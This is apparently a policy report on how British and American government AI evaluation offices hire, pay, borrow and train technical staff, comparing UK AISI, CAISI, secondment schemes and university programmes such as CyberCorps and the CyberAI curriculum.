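UK AISI raised its pay without changing the ordinary civil-service scales. It pays a base salary in line with a normal government grade, plus a "technical allowance". At Level 3 the base is £40,850 and the allowance is between £24,150 and £34,150. At Level 7 the base is £76,475 and the allowance is £68,525, almost half of the total. The institute also sets these salaries outside the framework that normally governs pay for digital and technology staff. The allowance is ordinary taxable pay, but the pension contribution depends only on the base, so a pound of allowance costs the government less than a pound of base salary.

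Hiring faster required a separate arrangement. British civil servants must normally win their posts in a fair and open competition, and the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this. In 2024 UK AISI told the Commission that the people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the Commission's response. The law already allowed exceptions where the needs of the civil service justified them, but a department needed the Commission's approval for each senior or highly paid person it wanted to appoint this way.

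The Commission's solution was a "class approval", in which it agrees in advance to a type of job and a way of choosing people for it. The department can then make several appointments without seeking approval for each one. UK AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it had hired. The Commission first approved a small number of posts, then raised the limit as the institute's reporting improved.

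Publication is another safeguard. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 people, 15 of whom worked for UK AISI on temporary appointments of 24 months. The other 18 were on secondment. Pay Band 2 is a rank in the senior civil service, but the Commission also counts people whose salary reaches that level, so the list includes research engineers as well as the heads of testing and alignment.

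That time limit is the main drawback. If everyone arrived by this route and left when the appointment ended, the office would have to replace half its staff every year. Departments can keep people past the limit only with the Commission's prior approval. A government that uses fast appointments to bring in experienced staff therefore also needs a way to give the best of them permanent jobs.

It is unclear how much time the arrangement saved. UK AISI still asks technical applicants for a written statement, one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, and the Commission gives no figure for how long these steps take. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology adviser, credits the process with enabling the institute "to compete successfully" for sought-after specialists. The Commission was satisfied enough to extend class approvals to other organisations.

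### What American law allows

American agencies already have a legal way to hire AI specialists quickly, called "direct-hire authority". OPM has granted it for technical AI roles until 2028. It lets a manager choose any qualified applicant without ranking them all or giving preference to military veterans. CAISI used it for the research scientist post in December 2025. The appointment could last up to four years without another competition, twice as long as the British appointments.

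The process was still off-putting in other ways. NIST's vacancy notice limited résumés to two pages, and staff would ignore anything beyond that. The successful candidate had to pass a drug test and disclose their finances every year. They might also have to serve a one-year trial. This would be a considerable risk for someone giving up $380,000 a year, because the job would end after the trial unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them advanced the public interest.

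Direct hire does not raise pay, but agencies have other powers that can. An agency can add a bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval, as long as total pay stays below the top rate for senior political appointees, which is $253,100 in 2026 according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*. With a 25% bonus, a scientist at the $197,200 ceiling could receive about $246,500, if the centre had the money. IFP adds that NIST can pay senior researchers above the ceiling through special scientific posts or excepted appointments. For particular jobs, OPM can also allow "critical position pay", which can exceed even the limit on total pay.

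Congress is considering a broader power. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), Jay Obernolte's bill to write the centre into law, would let the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 scientists and engineers without regard to the usual hiring and pay laws. They could earn as much as the Vice President, a little under $300,000. OpenAI's lowest salary for a safety researcher would then be about 1.3 times the government's highest, down from 1.9 times. Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew the amendment because he did not yet know the right number, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A Senate bill would also expand the power to hire technical AI experts, according to MeriTalk. The America First Policy Institute proposes going further by letting every agency hire up to 20 AI experts on flexible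 terms, a power the Pentagon already has.

### Who is allowed to apply

Britain recruits from a much larger pool than the United States. UK AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. Only its non-technical staff have to meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship or the right to live in Britain permanently. According to NIST, CAISI employs only US citizens, who must work in person in Washington or San Francisco.

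The American citizenship requirement excludes at least 60% of those who earn computer science doctorates in the US each year, according to NSF figures. AI companies have no such rule, and Anthropic sponsors visas for most of its permanent jobs. Admitting permanent residents, as the CyberCorps scholarship does, would give the centre more applicants without raising salaries.

There are security reasons for the restriction, since the centre works closely with the intelligence agencies. Britain handles the same problem through vetting. Everyone at UK AISI needs a basic check, but the two middle levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who arrives from abroad can start building tests at once but may wait years to see classified material. UK AISI's cyber team says it strongly prefers people who are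 eligible for the lower of the two middle clearances, which puts newcomers at some disadvantage. Still, most work on a model's abilities does not start from state secrets, so an office can divide the work by clearance.

### A cybersecurity hiring system that took seven years to start

The US Department of Homeland Security has tried to fix pay and hiring together through its Cyber Talent Management System, which lets managers set pay more flexibly, outside the usual grades. Instead of the usual screening, candidates go through what officials call a "rigorous process" of skills tests and interviews, Federal News Network reported. The system's design is close to what reformers want for AI evaluators.

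The Department of Homeland Security's Cyber Talent Management System hired far fewer people than planned. Congress approved the system in 2014, but the department did not launch it until 2021. The department expected to make 150 offers in the first fiscal year, yet had hired only 80 people after nearly two years, according to Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023). The first hire took six months. By the time of ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*, the total had reached 345 offers and 189 employees. The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, later put the number of hires at several hundred, against an original estimate of 2,000 (FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*).

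These numbers suggest that low pay was not the main obstacle. If candidates had been turning down the salaries, the department would have made plenty of offers and filled few posts. Some people who received offers had dropped out or not yet started, but the department also made far fewer offers than it had planned. Much of the delay came earlier, in writing the rules, building the assessments and persuading the department's many agencies to use them. The director of CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, told Congress that fitting the system into the department had "been a real project". Eric Hysen, the department's chief information officer, admitted that it had taken too long to start and that hiring was slower than expected.

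It is hard to tell whether the system was any faster than ordinary hiring. A GAO audit found that the department's agencies measured time to hire from different starting points (Government Executive, 2024). By January 2026, the department had taken steps to fix this, according to GAO.

UK AISI avoided most of these problems by asking for an exemption for one small office. It did not have to design a personnel system for a whole department, and the regulator could approve a few posts first and more later. The American centre would do better to follow that example. Direct-hire authority already exists, and 15 well-paid posts need no new bureaucracy, provided the Commerce Department does not spend years writing rules for them.

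### Paying people to stay at CISA

From 2015, CISA also paid extra to keep cybersecurity specialists who might otherwise leave for better-paid work. Those whose jobs qualified as a group received 10% of salary, and those with unusual skills received 20% to 25%, according to MeriTalk. Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, the agency spent more than $138 million on these payments.

After a 2023 hotline complaint, the inspector general audited the scheme and found it badly run. CISA had kept no records of who received the money or how much, as The Record's *DHS inspector general* reported in 2025. At least 240 people in support jobs who did not qualify received between $21,000 and $25,000 a year (FEDmanager's *Money Meant to Retain Top Cyber Talent Was Misused by CISA*). The agency also made $1.4 million in back payments that the rules did not permit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber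 Agency Wasted Federal Funds for Staffing, Watchdog Finds* (2025).

Even if all 240 support staff had received the payment in all five years, their payments would have come to $25 million to $30 million, about a fifth of the total. They therefore cannot account for MeriTalk's report that most of the money went to the wrong people. In Geller's *CISA audit sparks debate about cybersecurity pay incentives*, CISA staff said that the audit lacked context and could give the administration an excuse to end a vital scheme. They have an obvious interest in keeping the scheme, but the audit did not show that the payments failed to retain people. Without a list of recipients, nobody can compare how many of them left with how many of their colleagues left without receiving the payment.

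The lesson for an evaluation office is mostly administrative. The office should tie extra pay to specific posts and record every payment, as UK AISI does with its published levels and the Commission with its list of names. An office of 100 people can do this far more easily than CISA could. It should also expect less from a payment of CISA's size. An extra 25% may keep a network defender whose other offer is 30% higher, but it would do little to keep someone whom OpenAI offers more than double their current pay.

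### What attracts people besides pay

UK AISI employs more than 100 technical staff for around half of what a company might pay them, or less, so some people will accept a large pay cut to do this work. But this staff count doesn't show how many others turned the work down, or whether they were better.

UK AISI advertises several benefits that companies find hard to match. Its staff test unreleased models from more than one developer, whereas an OpenAI employee would normally see only OpenAI's, and Anthropic's fellows mostly use public models. The institute also offers plenty of computing power, freedom from product deadlines, the chance to publish, and direct influence on government. But it could lose its early access to models, because that access depends on companies that compete for its staff. Anthropic has reportedly withheld one model already.

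There is little direct evidence of what recruits want. UK AISI's careers page quotes Geoffrey Irving, who found the mix of technical and policy colleagues "extremely motivating", and Yarin Gal, who praised the institute's position "at the centre of the action". Neither mentions money, but employers choose such quotations to attract applicants. The page also says that both men have since left the posts they held, so enthusiasm for the mission did not keep them in those jobs indefinitely.

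The America First Policy Institute argues that many leading researchers choose an employer for its mission, its ideology and a start-up atmosphere. Its best evidence that government can appeal to these motives is the US Tech Force, which places technologists in federal agencies for one or two years. The scheme attracted over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month for about 1,000 places. But expressing interest takes little effort, and most of the applicants were probably not people a frontier AI company would hire.

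Low pay is only one of the reasons people avoid government jobs. In 2023 GAO found that NIST struggled to attract specialists partly because of low pay, a gender-imbalanced culture and the loss of knowledge when staff left, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate*. At the Department of Homeland Security, the inspector general cited complex clearance requirements and inconsistent hiring practices alongside pay. People may well accept half the salary for the mission and access, but they are less likely to do so if they have to wait months to start and then complete a year-long trial period.

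### Fairness, cost and a gap that keeps growing

Colleagues may resent the special treatment. A civil servant on a base salary of £76,475 with no allowance earns just over half as much as a UK AISI specialist with the same base. Appointing people without open competition also risks favouritism, which the recruitment rules exist to prevent. In 2024–25 the Commission recorded 234 breaches of its recruitment principles across the civil service, up from 71 a year earlier. They included highly paid appointments that departments made without the required approval, according to Civil Service World's *Which departments need to improve their recruitment practices?*. Most of the increase came from a new, more thorough audit.

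Supporters of special pay can reply that the exceptions are few and visible. The Civil Service Commission considered 442 exceptions between January and November 2025, slightly fewer than in the same months of 2024, according to its *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (2025). It also reviewed appointments that departments had made under their own powers after the 2024 election, and was "largely satisfied" with how they had used exceptions (Civil Service Commission, 2025). The pay difference is harder to defend to an equally hard-working colleague, but without it the office would probably lose its specialists, and the colleague would be no better off.

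The cost is manageable for a well-funded office. IFP's equipped American centre would have about 185 staff, of whom perhaps 160 would be technical. Raising each of those from $195,200 to OpenAI's minimum of $380,000 would cost

160 × $184,800 ≈ $30 million a year,

on top of a budget of $84 million, and somewhat more once benefits rise with pay. In Britain, an extra £150,000 for each of 100 specialists would come to £15 million, a little under a quarter of UK AISI's yearly funding. For an office with a fixed budget the trade-off is harsher. The American centre's $10 million pays for about 22 people at present, but would pay for only 16 if they all earned $380,000.

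Sceptics also point out that companies can always outbid a government, particularly with equity, but an office only has to pay enough for mission and access to make up the difference. Each step towards company pay should add some people willing to accept that trade. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that more resources would help to recruit evaluators, FedScoop reported. A few dozen government hires are also unlikely to start a bidding war with companies that employ thousands.

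Higher salaries cannot make up for lost equity. A company employee who joins the US government may have to sell most of their technology shares and give up future ones. An extra $100,000 a year will matter little to someone who expects those shares to multiply in value. Higher pay is therefore more likely to attract people who have not yet joined a company, or who have already made their money at one.

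## Borrowing specialists for a fixed term

Someone with valuable shares in an AI company may refuse to resign for a government job but agree to work there for a year on secondment, which lets them keep their old job and avoids the pay gap. Supporters of secondments also argue that knowledge of frontier AI dates so quickly that a steady flow of people fresh from the field would serve an evaluation office better than career staff.

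No model completed UK AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones until April 2026, so an engineer who left a company in early 2025 had probably never worked there with a model that could complete it. If everyone in an office stays for one year, the average member left their old job six months ago, compared with two and a half years ago if everyone stays for five.

Evaluators can stay current while working for government, as UK AISI's staff do by testing unreleased models from several developers. However, they lack inside knowledge of how companies train their models. A recent arrival from one of these companies could help most with this, but the knowledge is usually a trade secret, and someone who plans to return to the company cannot freely share it.

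### Whom American agencies can borrow

The main American law for borrowing specialists is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* covers people from state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres and certain non-profits. It does not cover companies, so CAISI cannot use the Act to borrow an engineer from OpenAI or Anthropic. It could borrow a professor, or perhaps a researcher from a non-profit that tests AI models, if the non-profit mainly serves governments or universities. The person must have held a career post with their employer for at least 90 days. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* also rules out students who work as research assistants, which excludes many of the people who know the newest methods.

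An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. Most people come "on detail", which means the university still employs and pays them, while the agency repays all, some or none of the cost. The agreement should guarantee them their old job, or a comparable one, when they return. While in government, they must follow the main federal ethics laws, so they may not work on a matter in which they or their employer has a financial interest.

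The Act has worked well on a small scale. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) examined its use at the Departments of Defense and Energy, NASA and the General Services Administration. Officials at all four said they could bring people in faster than through ordinary hiring. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said academics liked working on a major federal project without giving up tenure. It had borrowed one specialist to manage AI research, which it said led to major innovations in voice recognition.

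Even so, borrowed staff made up less than 1% of each agency's civilian workforce, and fewer than 100 people a year began an assignment at any one agency. Officials blamed poor awareness of the programme and limits on pay, among other things. At the Energy Department, some candidates declined because of restrictions on what they could do after leaving. These figures are weak evidence of what a small office could achieve, since even five borrowed specialists would be a large addition to CAISSI.

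NSF relies far more heavily on borrowed academics, whom it calls rotators. In August 2012 they made up about 12% of its workforce and held 31% of its programme director posts, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General (2021). The drawbacks the inspector general listed were "almost constant turnover", higher costs and people who did not know how the federal government works. NSF's *IPA Rotator Study* (2022) credits rotators with deepening the agency's connections to institutions around the country. But GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018) notes that rotators and permanent staff work so closely together that their contributions are hard to evaluate separately. NSF's experience therefore shows that an agency can depend on rotators for many years, but it does not show that they improve the agency's work.

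The cost to the government depends on how much the home institution agrees to pay. The Energy Department persuaded the home institution to pay at least 15% of the cost in seven of the nine assignments GAO reviewed, saving an average of $33,000 per assignment. NASA stopped asking for a 10% contribution because most universities could not pay it. IFP lists such assignments among the "piecemeal" measures that CAISSI could use at short notice, and doubts that they would be enough for even the limited version of the centre.

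NIST can also host guest researchers, who work on a NIST project under a written agreement without becoming its employees. Their home institution normally keeps paying them. In December 2025 the centre, then still named CAISI, listed guest research as one way to join its work, alongside federal jobs and collaborations with non-profits.

Philanthropists pay for some fellowships. TechCongress pays technologists to spend about a year in a congressional office, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service supports fellows in agencies, Congress and think tanks for up to two years. The host gets a specialist at little or no cost, but the arrangement raises questions about the funder's influence, as privately funded assignments to the Biden White House did. IFP favours a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could raise private money for large fellowship programmes to support CAISI. Congress has not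 yet passed the bill to create the foundation.

### Borrowing from companies

Congress has given few agencies the power to exchange staff with companies, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges*. The Pentagon has had a working scheme since 2018, in which the company keeps paying its employee and may not recover the salary through federal contracts. The Partnership's *Trading Places* (2021) sets out the conflict-of-interest rules, which require financial disclosure and ethics training and forbid participants to see non-public information of business value.

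That last rule would be a severe constraint in an evaluation office, because a rival's unreleased model is this kind of information. Ordinary ethics laws would also keep an OpenAI engineer away from OpenAI's models. The engineer could still do useful work by building tests or studying Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, but an office most needs frontier expertise for other work.

The Defense Department, now called the Department of War, has since made its scheme more attractive to companies. Federal law restricts how former officials may deal with the government. The department's *PPTE Fact Sheet* (2026) says that these restrictions no longer apply automatically to company employees on the exchange. This removes the deterrent that lost the Energy Department some candidates, but it also removes a safeguard.

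The US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025, is a much larger attempt to bring in people from industry, with plans for about 1,000 places a year. Most recruits are early in their careers, and experienced managers from companies lead the teams. LawAI's *US Tech Force* explains that OPM recruits and assesses the applicants, but the agencies hire them, pay them and choose their projects. Agencies use an excepted appointment known as Schedule A.

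OPM launched the US Tech Force with 29 partner companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Intelligence Community News' *OPM launches US Tech Force*. It later added nine more, including Scale AI and Cisco. Anthropic is on neither list. Partners offer training, nominate employees for temporary service and help participants find private-sector jobs afterwards.

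Employees nominated by a partner either resign or take unpaid leave. In March 2026 the Justice Department decided that those on leave could keep company shares they had been promised but did not yet own, as Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* reported. The decision removes one of the main financial obstacles to government service, and OPM expected it to matter mainly for the 100 or more managers it was recruiting from companies. But the department's opinion assumed that people on leave would stay out of any matter affecting their company. Someone modernising a benefits system can avoid such matters fairly easily, whereas an evaluator from a frontier AI company would have to avoid much of the office's work.

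Tech Force has grown more slowly than planned. By May 2026 agencies had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, half the target for the first cohort, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). About 190 recruits were waiting to begin in May, so finding willing people was evidently not the main problem then. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained that onboarding took too long.

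Still, the programme hired 500 people in less than a year, about twice as many as the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired in its first year. None of the 500 has completed a two-year term, so it is too early to say how many will stay in government. They also mostly modernise federal computer systems rather than test frontier models. LawAI suggests adding AI evaluation to the programme, partly because the chance to do national security work could attract better applicants.

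### Secondments in Britain and the EU

In a 2024 job advert, UK AISI offered posts lasting 12 to 24 months, through a temporary appointment, a loan or a secondment. A loan brings in a civil servant from another department. Another advert from that year offered secondments to staff of certain public bodies. Secondees need their employer's approval and remain its employees, according to Civil Service Careers' *Civil Service Secondments*. UK AISI's *Expression of Interest* states that their benefits may differ from those of directly employed staff.

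Such arrangements are financially easier for a university than for an AI company. The institute's parent department takes secondees through an Open Source AI Fellowship, which repays the home employer's actual salary costs up to £85,000 a year, according to C2D3's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025). On those terms, a company that lent a researcher earning £260,000, the bottom of Anthropic's London range, would have to pay the other £175,000 itself. It might do so to gain influence or goodwill, which is one reason to examine such an offer closely.

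Britain also runs a general scheme for digital specialists. It offers placements of 6 to 12 months and requires applicants to declare outside interests, according to Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2026). UK AISI seems to want longer stays for some of its technical work. One of its adverts, reproduced by Tech Nation as *Cyber Security researcher*, specifies at least 24 months and at least four days a week.

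The EU's equivalent is the seconded national expert. A national ministry, regulator or other public body lends an official to the European Commission and continues to pay their salary, while the Commission adds a living allowance. The secondment normally lasts up to two years at first and can be extended to four in total. Experts must act in the Commission's interest and avoid conflicts with their home employer. The EU AI Office can use this route to borrow a specialist from a national regulator but not from a company. The American IPA also excludes companies.

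### What Industry 100 achieved

The nearest cybersecurity precedent for borrowing specialists from companies is Industry 100, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) launched in 2017. It was meant to let industry specialists "test and challenge" the government's thinking, according to UKAuthority's *National Cyber Security Centre says it still has roles to fill*. The specialists keep their ordinary jobs and work with the NCSC for between one day a month and one day a week. Their employers still pay them, and all must pass a security check.

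By October 2025 the scheme had a record 160 members, 43 of whom had joined that year, according to the NCSC. Members had researched cyber risks to aviation, including satellite navigation, and helped to develop a system for sharing information about threats. Their hosts rated more than 80% of them as valuable, highly valuable or indispensable. However, the hosts had little reason to rate free help harshly, and the ratings do not measure what the NCSC would have achieved without that help.

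The total amount of work is also small. All 160 would supply the equivalent of 32 full-time staff if they each came one day a week, or about eight if they each came one day a month.

For an evaluation office, part-time secondments suit advice better than testing. A biologist on a day's visit could judge whether a chatbot's recipe would work, and a bank's security engineer could point out where a simulated network is unrealistic. Neither could run an evaluation that has to be finished within days of receiving a new model. Industry 100's members mostly help to defend organisations like their own, so their employers' interests usually match the government's. An AI company's interests are less likely to match those of the office that tests its models.

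### What short assignments cost

The shorter the term, the larger the share of paid time that goes on clearing and training people:

share lost = months to clear and train ÷ months in the term.

Suppose an office has ten posts and each new person needs three months before they can do useful work. Over three years, the office pays for 360 months of work. With one-year assignments, it brings in 30 people and loses 90 of those months. With three-year terms, it brings in ten people and loses only 30, which leaves 60 more months of useful work.

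| Arrangement over three years | People to clear and train | Months lost | Productive months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten posts, one-year terms | 30 | 90 | 270 |
| Ten posts, three-year terms | 10 | 30 | 330 |
| Four trained permanent staff, six posts on one-year terms | 18 | 54 | 306 |
| Ten posts, one-year terms, clearance finished before arrival | 30 | 30 | 330 |

The last row assumes that clearance takes two of the three months. If the office finishes clearance while people are still in their old jobs, one-year terms yield as many productive months as three-year terms with clearance after arrival. Otherwise, one-year terms yield 270 productive months rather than 330, and newcomers' fresh knowledge would have to make each of those months worth about 22% more to compensate. That is plausible for a specialist in the newest training methods, but less so for an engineer who maintains a cyber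 range.

Three months may also be optimistic. LawAI reports that American clearances typically take two to six months, and longer in complicated cases. Someone who waited six months on the payroll and then trained for one month would have five months left in a one-year assignment. Agencies can grant interim clearances, which let people start while the full investigation continues, but they use them unevenly. LawAI suspects that agencies overestimate the risk that the final clearance will be denied. An office can also give newcomers unclassified work while they wait, as UK AISI does with researchers from abroad.

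### Keeping knowledge and avoiding dependence

The calculation leaves out the knowledge that departing staff take with them. They may be the only people who know why a test has an odd scoring rule, or which earlier result came from a set-up error. Overlapping terms help preserve this knowledge. If each successor on a one-year term arrived a month before the predecessor left, the office would pay for ten extra months of staff time a year, about 8% more. Staggering the start dates costs almost nothing and prevents half the team from leaving at once.

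A permanent core is better protection because its members remember several generations of models and tests. American agencies need one anyway, because OPM's guidance lets borrowed staff lead a project and assign work but not write annual performance ratings or discipline federal employees.

Dependence on the lender is harder to fix. Either side can end an IPA assignment at any time, and it ends automatically if the person leaves the home employer. Lenders may also be unwilling to part with their best people. Officials at the agencies GAO studied rarely lent out their own staff because they could not spare them for years, and an AI company short of evaluators would probably lend few for the same reason. A company could also recall its staff during a dispute with government, much as Anthropic reportedly withheld a model from UK AISI. Borrowing from several universities and non-profits reduces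 this risk, but they can supply little recent experience of building frontier models.

A guaranteed return to their old employer makes specialists willing to come, but it also lets them leave easily if conditions are poor. Harvey and Hiar (2025) reported in *‘Handcuffed’: NSF travel freeze threatens to drive out talent* that a travel freeze at NSF that year kept staff from carrying out some basic duties and threatened to drive out its rotators.

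Government could do more to keep specialists who want to stay. OPM tells agencies not to offer permanent posts to people on IPA assignments. LawAI proposes giving people who complete a Tech Force term up to three years to take a permanent federal post without open competition. They could return to industry, catch up with the latest methods and then come back to government. The president could grant this right by executive order. A new House bill would also give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

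## Training evaluators in universities and using outside institutions

CAISSI can borrow a professor for two years only because a university employs that professor the rest of the time. Supporters of university training argue that evaluation needs a lasting field of expertise, with its own teachers, methods and junior posts, and that no single office can sustain one. The American centre has money for about 22 people and was not hiring in September 2026. A university, a national laboratory or an independent evaluator can keep specialists employed through a hiring freeze, and government can call on them later.

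A small office also cannot employ an expert on every danger a model might pose, and it may need a virologist for only three weeks a year. Outside bodies such as universities and non-profits can also hire foreign specialists, whereas CAISI employs only US citizens.

The American government already gets much of its technical expertise from outside research organisations. Six of the 15 largest employers of CyberCorps graduates are organisations of this kind, including MITRE, Sandia National Laboratories and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. By NSF's count, these six have hired 911 graduates, about 17% of everyone who has finished the programme. Several of them do classified work, so they could run tests whose results the government wants to keep secret.

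Academics who run CyberCorps at their universities told CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that they wanted NSF to judge the programme by more than the share of graduates who enter federal government. If the aim is to build a field, a graduate who joins an independent evaluator or stays to teach also counts as a success.

### Accredited centres and the CyberAI curriculum

In cybersecurity, the US National Security Agency (NSA) has been building such a field since 1999. It designates colleges and universities as National Centers of Academic Excellence in cyber defence, cyber operations or cyber research. According to NSA's *National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity*, each must have a validated programme of study, meaning a series of courses and experiences that a student can complete as part of a degree or certificate. NSA also looks at the quality of teaching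 staff, outreach to high schools and whether the institution practises the security it teaches, as CAE Community's *Program Book 2024* (2024) explains. The first group had seven members. There are now nearly 500, according to the Department of War's information office (DoW CIO, 2026).

A network of this size can spread a new subject quickly. In March 2024 NSF awarded $530,000 to a team at Towson University in Maryland to write an AI curriculum for the centres (Towson University, *Building a cyber AI workforce*). Twelve experts completed it in under five months, according to *CyberAI* by Kaza, Taylor and colleagues. AI assistants helped them draft the learning outcomes, and more than 200 people contributed.

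The curriculum has two branches, which share seven foundation units on subjects such as programming, machine learning and AI law. SecureAI, the branch on securing AI, adds six core units: computer science, advanced mathematics, machine-learning algorithms, deep learning, adversarial learning and the security of an AI system throughout its life. AICyber, the branch on using AI for security, adds three, on networking, network defence and AI for security assessment. Students in each branch also take one optional unit.

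SecureAI is much closer to what an evaluation office needs, because it covers adversarial learning, the study of how to fool or corrupt a model. But model evaluation appears in only one of the two optional units, so a student can complete SecureAI without studying it. Neither branch has a unit on biology or on designing experiments.

Most universities have chosen AICyber, the less demanding branch. In the 2025 pilot, 12 of the 16 institutions applied for it and four applied for SecureAI. NIST's *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that by July 2026 NSA had validated programmes at 12 institutions, ten of them in AICyber and three in SecureAI, with Old Dominion University offering both. CAE Community's *The National CAE in Cybersecurity Program* limits the CyberAI designation to institutions that already hold a designation in cyber defence or cyber operations,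 which excludes universities that are strong in machine learning but have never sought either.

### A teaching hospital for cybersecurity

Students also need practice on real problems. At Oregon State University, final-year computer science students get it in the university's security operations centre, ORTSOC, which defends the networks of school districts, towns and other public bodies. Bobba and Nevin, who run the centre, adapted the rotations that trainee doctors make between hospital departments. Supervised by professionals, the students move between tasks such as monitoring networks, testing them for weaknesses and responding to attacks.

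ORTSOC has grown from about 30 students in 2023 to 90 in 2026 and serves more than 20 clients, according to Oregon State University's *Oregon State's ORTSOC is preparing students*. This year the centre stopped at least one ransomware attack before it started. The university says client fees help to cover professional staff and software.

Each student works 10 to 12 hours a week for an academic year. Together, the 90 students supply

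90 × 10 to 12 = 900 to 1,080 hours a week,

or as much as 22 to 27 full-time staff. That is about the size of CAISSI, although students need far more supervision. Each of them gets 300 to 360 hours of practice over a 30-week year, the equivalent of about two months in a full-time job.

A university could set up an evaluation clinic along the same lines. Students might test a chatbot that a city council plans to put on its website, or try to get past the safeguards of a model whose weights anyone can download. The council would get a test it could not otherwise afford. Frontier evaluation would be harder to teach this way. A security centre receives a steady stream of alerts, and an experienced analyst can often tell quickly whether a student has judged one correctly. But new frontier models arrive irregularly and under confidentiality agreements, and evaluators may have only days to report.

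### Doctorates and residencies

The usual training for a research post is a doctorate. Britain's centres for doctoral training admit students in cohorts, teach them together at first and then support their individual research, usually over about four years. American doctorates often take five years or more. CyberCorps pays for at most three of those years. Funding all three would cost about $240,000 for a student whose tuition is $25,000 a year.

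Residencies are much shorter, placing people who already have some training with experienced researchers for a few months. GovAI, which studies AI governance, offers three months of independent research with seminars and expert advice (GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*). That suits a future policy adviser better than someone who will build tests. On the technical side, UK AISI counts experience of MATS, a mentoring programme in AI safety research, in favour of applicants to one of its research teams.

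Anthropic pays each American fellow about $65,000 for its four-month security fellowship, so one CyberCorps doctorate costs more than paying three fellows. But companies run residencies partly to recruit for themselves, so a government that wants to hire the graduates would do better to run its own.

In June 2026, UK AISI advertised a six-month post for recent master's graduates and early-stage doctoral students. The salary is £32,500 to £37,500 for the six months. CAISI takes part in a similar scheme, the NRC Research Associateship Program, which the National Academies run. In September, when none of CAISI's own teams was hiring, NIST still listed February and August application rounds for the programme.

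Someone with a good mentor may be able to learn to run an established kind of test in a few months. Learning to recognise that a test measures the wrong thing probably takes longer, and the research training of a doctorate helps with this.

### Can new graduates do the work?

In the latest evaluation of CyberCorps, 72% of supervisors said that graduates were better than other employees in similar positions, and 92% were satisfied with the interns, according to NSF. About 14% of graduates who had recently completed their service had been sent on remedial training to learn basic skills that their degree had not taught them. These results suggest that universities can prepare people well for cybersecurity jobs. But they rest on opinion, and the supervisors were comparing graduates with their peers in cybersecurity, not with people who evaluate frontier AI.

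Job notices are a better guide to what evaluation offices want. UK AISI published four useful examples in June and July 2026: *Research Assistant*, *Research Engineer*, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* and *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. The American examples, which predate CAISI's change of name, are a research scientist post advertised in December 2025 (NIST, 2025), a security post advertised in February 2026 (NIST, *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security*, 2026) and a post for a specialist in offensive cyber operations.

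| Post | Main requirements | Could a new graduate fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI research assistant | Bachelor's degree, coding, statistics, experience of experiments on people | Yes |
| UK AISI research engineer, societal impacts | Good Python, experience in data, machine-learning or web engineering, ability to follow recent research | Yes, a strong one |
| UK AISI security engineer | Production-quality code and cloud experience, but no career in security | Yes, with some practical experience |
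| UK AISI researcher, model transparency | Record of high-quality work; for scientists, hands-on research with language models | Only with a research record |
| CAISI agent security | A year of specialist experience in AI software, machine-learning research or cybersecurity | Rarely |
| CAISI research scientist | A year of specialist experience and peer-reviewed publications | Rarely, and probably only with a doctorate |
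| CAISI cyber specialist | Degree, a year of offensive cyber experience, current top-secret clearance | No |

UK AISI has openings for beginners, mainly in engineering and in experiments on how people use AI. It tells applicants for the security engineering post that it expects their knowledge of security "to grow on the job", with mentoring. The American posts are much harder for beginners to get. For both the research scientist and agent security posts, NIST does not accept education as a substitute for experience.

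The year of experience must also be at the level of GS-12, a fairly senior grade on the federal pay scale. New employees usually start at GS-9 with a master's degree and at GS-11 with a doctorate. On a common federal career ladder, they can rise from GS-9 to GS-11 after a year and to GS-12 a year later. A graduate with a master's degree would therefore need about three years to qualify, and one with a doctorate about two. Research before graduation could shorten this, because NIST counts unpaid experience.

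A CyberCorps graduate with a two-year obligation would thus become eligible about a year after completing it. The most promising route into CAISI may be through another agency. Someone who spent three years at the NSA, the programme's largest employer, could leave with the offensive cyber experience and the clearance that NIST requires of its cyber specialist. This makes CyberCorps more useful to the centre than the centre's entry requirements suggest, but only if graduates stay in government long enough to move there.

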